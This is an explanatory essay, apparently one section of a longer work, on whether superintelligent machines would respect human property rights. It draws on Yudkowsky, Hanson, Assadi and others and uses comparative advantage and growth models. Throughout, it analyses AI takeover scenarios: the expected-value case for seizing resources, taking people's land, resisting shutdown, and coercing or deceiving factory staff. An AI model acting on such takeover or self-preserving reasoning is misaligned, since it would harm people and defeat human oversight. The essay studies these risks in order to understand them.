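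Leading companies now publish less about their methods, so their improvements may spread more slowly in future. Yudkowsky also argued that people would fall behind the machines as a group even if no single project pulled ahead. AI systems could trade every improvement with one another, but they could not install those improvements in human brains, so people would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology.

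### Why machines might respect property

If many machines became far more capable than people, they could either buy what people own or take it. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that is the first to get advanced nanotechnology might gain 10 units of whatever it values by sharing and trading, and 1,000 by taking over. If a failed takeover left it with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent.

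Hanson replied that selfish agents can cooperate well if institutions enforce their agreements. Machines would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves, so they would be reluctant to damage those institutions by attacking people. He also warned that expecting a war can cause one, because a project that announces a plan to take over the world gives everyone else a reason to attack it first.

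Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops this into a proposal to let AI systems own property. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans explains part of their restraint, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where output fell drastically as the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops, though the civil war makes it hard to tell how much of the damage the seizures did.

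Machines that owned property under the same laws as people would have the same reason for restraint. The AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) argues that property rights have been a useful way to coordinate throughout human history, so very capable AIs would want them too. Even a machine that cared only about paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips.

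The argument is most convincing if machines can get rich peacefully. Suppose they came to own 90 per cent of everything through trade. In Yudkowsky's units, trade would then be worth 900 instead of 10. A machine that risked its whole share to take the remaining tenth would need a better than 90 per cent chance of success to gain on average.

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that basic private-law rights for AI have to come before any further regulation. According to Assadi, they assume that machines will want to buy human labour, while his own argument would hold even if human labour were worthless.

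People would also have to keep their side of the bargain, and voters might be tempted to confiscate the wealth of rich machines. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *Beyond Control*, a forum post in favour of AI rights. The reply was that, in Salib and Goldstein's model, people eventually gain so much from repeated trade that confiscation would make them worse off. This argument holds only if voters look far enough ahead, which governments have often failed to do.

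### Property rights that leave people out

Assadi names three situations in which his argument fails. One AI might become so dominant that it doesn't need anyone else's trust. Many AIs might become able to coordinate without property rights. Or AIs might respect one another's property rights but ignore everyone else's.

The first is most likely after a sudden explosion in capability. Assadi gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5 to 10 per cent chance. If Davidson's estimate of 10 to 40 per cent for a similar event is right, the proposal would be much less safe.

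*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concentrates on the third. It argues that one AI could take people's property without making other AIs fear for theirs, just as nobody concludes that a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his own hens. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a new AI that both trusted. People could not do either, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. The supplement compares human ownership of most of the Earth to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. It is easy to predict that the human residents would change those laws, but hard to say when.

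Assadi responds to much of this, arguing that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. People, unlike hens and mice, can negotiate and sign contracts. Amazon is far more organised than an ice cream seller on a beach, but it doesn't take the seller's stock. Assadi also doubts that the world would divide neatly into AIs and people, because both would work in the same organisations and some disputes would be between mixed groups.

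These answers are reasonable while machines still work closely with people, but they may not hold afterwards. Slave-owning societies protected the property of free people for centuries while allowing enslaved people to own little or nothing. Taking from one group need not frighten everyone else if the boundary between the groups is clear, as it is between people and machines.

Assadi's own historical examples illustrate the same danger. He thinks Britain's colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century is the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited the people who carried it out. The settlers had far better technology, and the Tasmanians had no central authority for them to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if AIs joined the existing economy gradually.

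### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that being rich doesn't make anyone generous. He therefore doubts that powerful machines would leave the Earth alone, as some people expect, just because the solar system has so much more to offer. The Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

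If a machine cared about people even slightly, keeping them alive would take very little of its energy. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In that case, people would survive mainly because the machine cared, not because the solar system is large. He also doesn't expect companies to stop at machines with modest wants. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with one small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

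Yudkowsky is right that a machine with no interest in people would have no reason to give them anything. But by his figure, it would also gain very little by taking their sunlight. If other machines could punish the theft by taking everything the machine had, even a one in two billion chance of punishment would outweigh the gain.

That calculation applies only to a machine that already controls most of the Sun's energy. Early on, nearly all the chips, factories and power stations it could use are on Earth, and taking them might multiply its resources many times. It might also take them to prevent people from switching it off or building a rival. The danger of theft is therefore greatest when the machine still has few resources but is already strong enough to get away with it.

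### What comparative advantage guarantees

Another hope is that people will always have something to sell. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result known as the law of comparative advantage.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 programs or deliver 20 parcels, while a person can write one program or deliver two parcels. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to deliver one parcel, the machine could write five programs, while the person could write only half of one. If they trade at two programs per parcel, the person can spend an hour delivering two parcels and receive four programs instead of writing one. The machine gives up four programs but saves enough time to write ten.

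Ricardo's law does not guarantee that the person can live on the proceeds. Since the machine does in one hour what takes the person ten, nobody will pay the person more per hour than a tenth of what a machine costs to run for an hour. If food and shelter cost $20 a day, a person working eight hours a day must earn $2.50 an hour, which nobody will pay once a machine costs less than $25 an hour to run.

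| Cost of an hour of machine time | Person's land | Most the person can earn in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | none | $40 |
| $25 | none | $20 |
| $5 | none | $4 |
| $5 | rented to a machine for $150 a day | $154 |
| $5 | seized by a machine | $4 |

In the third row, the person and the machine both still gain from trade, but the person starves. Cheap machines might also lower the price of food, but growing food takes land, and that land may earn more if machines use it.

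The last two rows show why the law doesn't rule out theft either. The machine saves $150 a day in rent by seizing the land, and loses at most $4 worth of labour if the person then dies or refuses to work. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. He adds that European settlers often found Native Americans' land more profitable than trade with its owners.

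Owning something valuable, under a legal system that enforces ownership, protects the person in the fourth row, while their labour hardly matters. Some people might still earn a good living from work that customers want a human to do, such as acting or nursing, but only if those customers have money to spend.

### Whose capital?

Capital, meaning money and the equipment it buys, such as data centres, will probably matter more than ever once machines can do all the work, although some people expect money to stop mattering. At present a rich investor can't simply buy the best research, because outstanding researchers are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to move. If a model does the research instead, anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies. Investors could then buy skilled work directly, and people without capital would have little to bargain with.

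Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how machines that can do human jobs could affect incomes. Total labour is H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of these machines. While the machines are too expensive to use, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough to compete, an employer will pay a person no more than a machine costs, so wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

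With numbers Hanson considers conservative, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months, while wages halve every two years. After ten years at those rates, a $50,000 salary would fall to about $1,600. Total output would grow about 90-fold, so someone who began with $5,000 a year from investments and kept the same share of the world's capital would receive about $450,000 a year. Keeping that share requires reinvesting as fast as everyone else, so a person who has to spend all of the $5,000 on food would own a shrinking share of the economy.

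Wages recover in a variant of the model where people keep buying some services that only humans can provide. If those services account for 5 per cent of output, human wages grow along with the economy, which then doubles every 27 months.

Who owns the machines makes no difference in the model, but it is crucial for people. If people own the machines, they also own the machines' earnings, and even a very capable machine could have no money of its own. If machines can own property, they can save their wages and buy more machines. Companies run entirely by software are an intermediate case, and they might buy shares in other such companies. Slate Star Codex tentatively suggests that the chain of ownership should always end with human investors. Those investors could legally own an economy they neither understood nor controlled.

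Owning capital gives people power only if somebody will enforce their claims to it. Hanson thought future societies would refuse to enforce any system that gave most of the world's income to a few "ancients", such as people who had lived on from our time. He expected those societies to protect more limited rights, for example to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. That would leave people with a tiny fraction of a vast income, which he thought was plenty to live on. Yudkowsky objected that machines could easily agree to give people nothing.

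### When money would stop a machine

A lack of money constrains a machine as long as it needs things from suppliers who can refuse to provide them and somebody can stop it from taking them without paying. It would no longer need money if it could make everything itself or if nobody could enforce ownership.

Both conditions largely hold in 2026. A machine could steal computing time, but producing new chips would still require thousands of engineers to come to work. Seizing a chip factory would be of little use if its staff walked out. The machine could try to threaten or deceive them, but it would have to keep this up for years, at many companies in several countries.

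Automation would weaken both conditions. Once robots ran the chip factories, a machine that controlled the robots would no longer need willing engineers. People could enforce their property rights only if AI systems obeyed them, once those systems ran the banks, police and armies. A country could slow this down by keeping people in charge of its weapons or of a few essential steps, such as making the machines that print chips. This would make the country somewhat less efficient and, as with a ban on automated factories, competition would make it hard to sustain.

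Even then, a machine might still need money. If Assadi is right about the value of property rights, other machines would insist on payment and punish theft. These rules would limit what any one machine could do, but they would protect people only if the machines also enforced human claims. A steel company run by one machine might have to pay for every robot it bought from a company run by another, while a person who owned no shares in either company received nothing.
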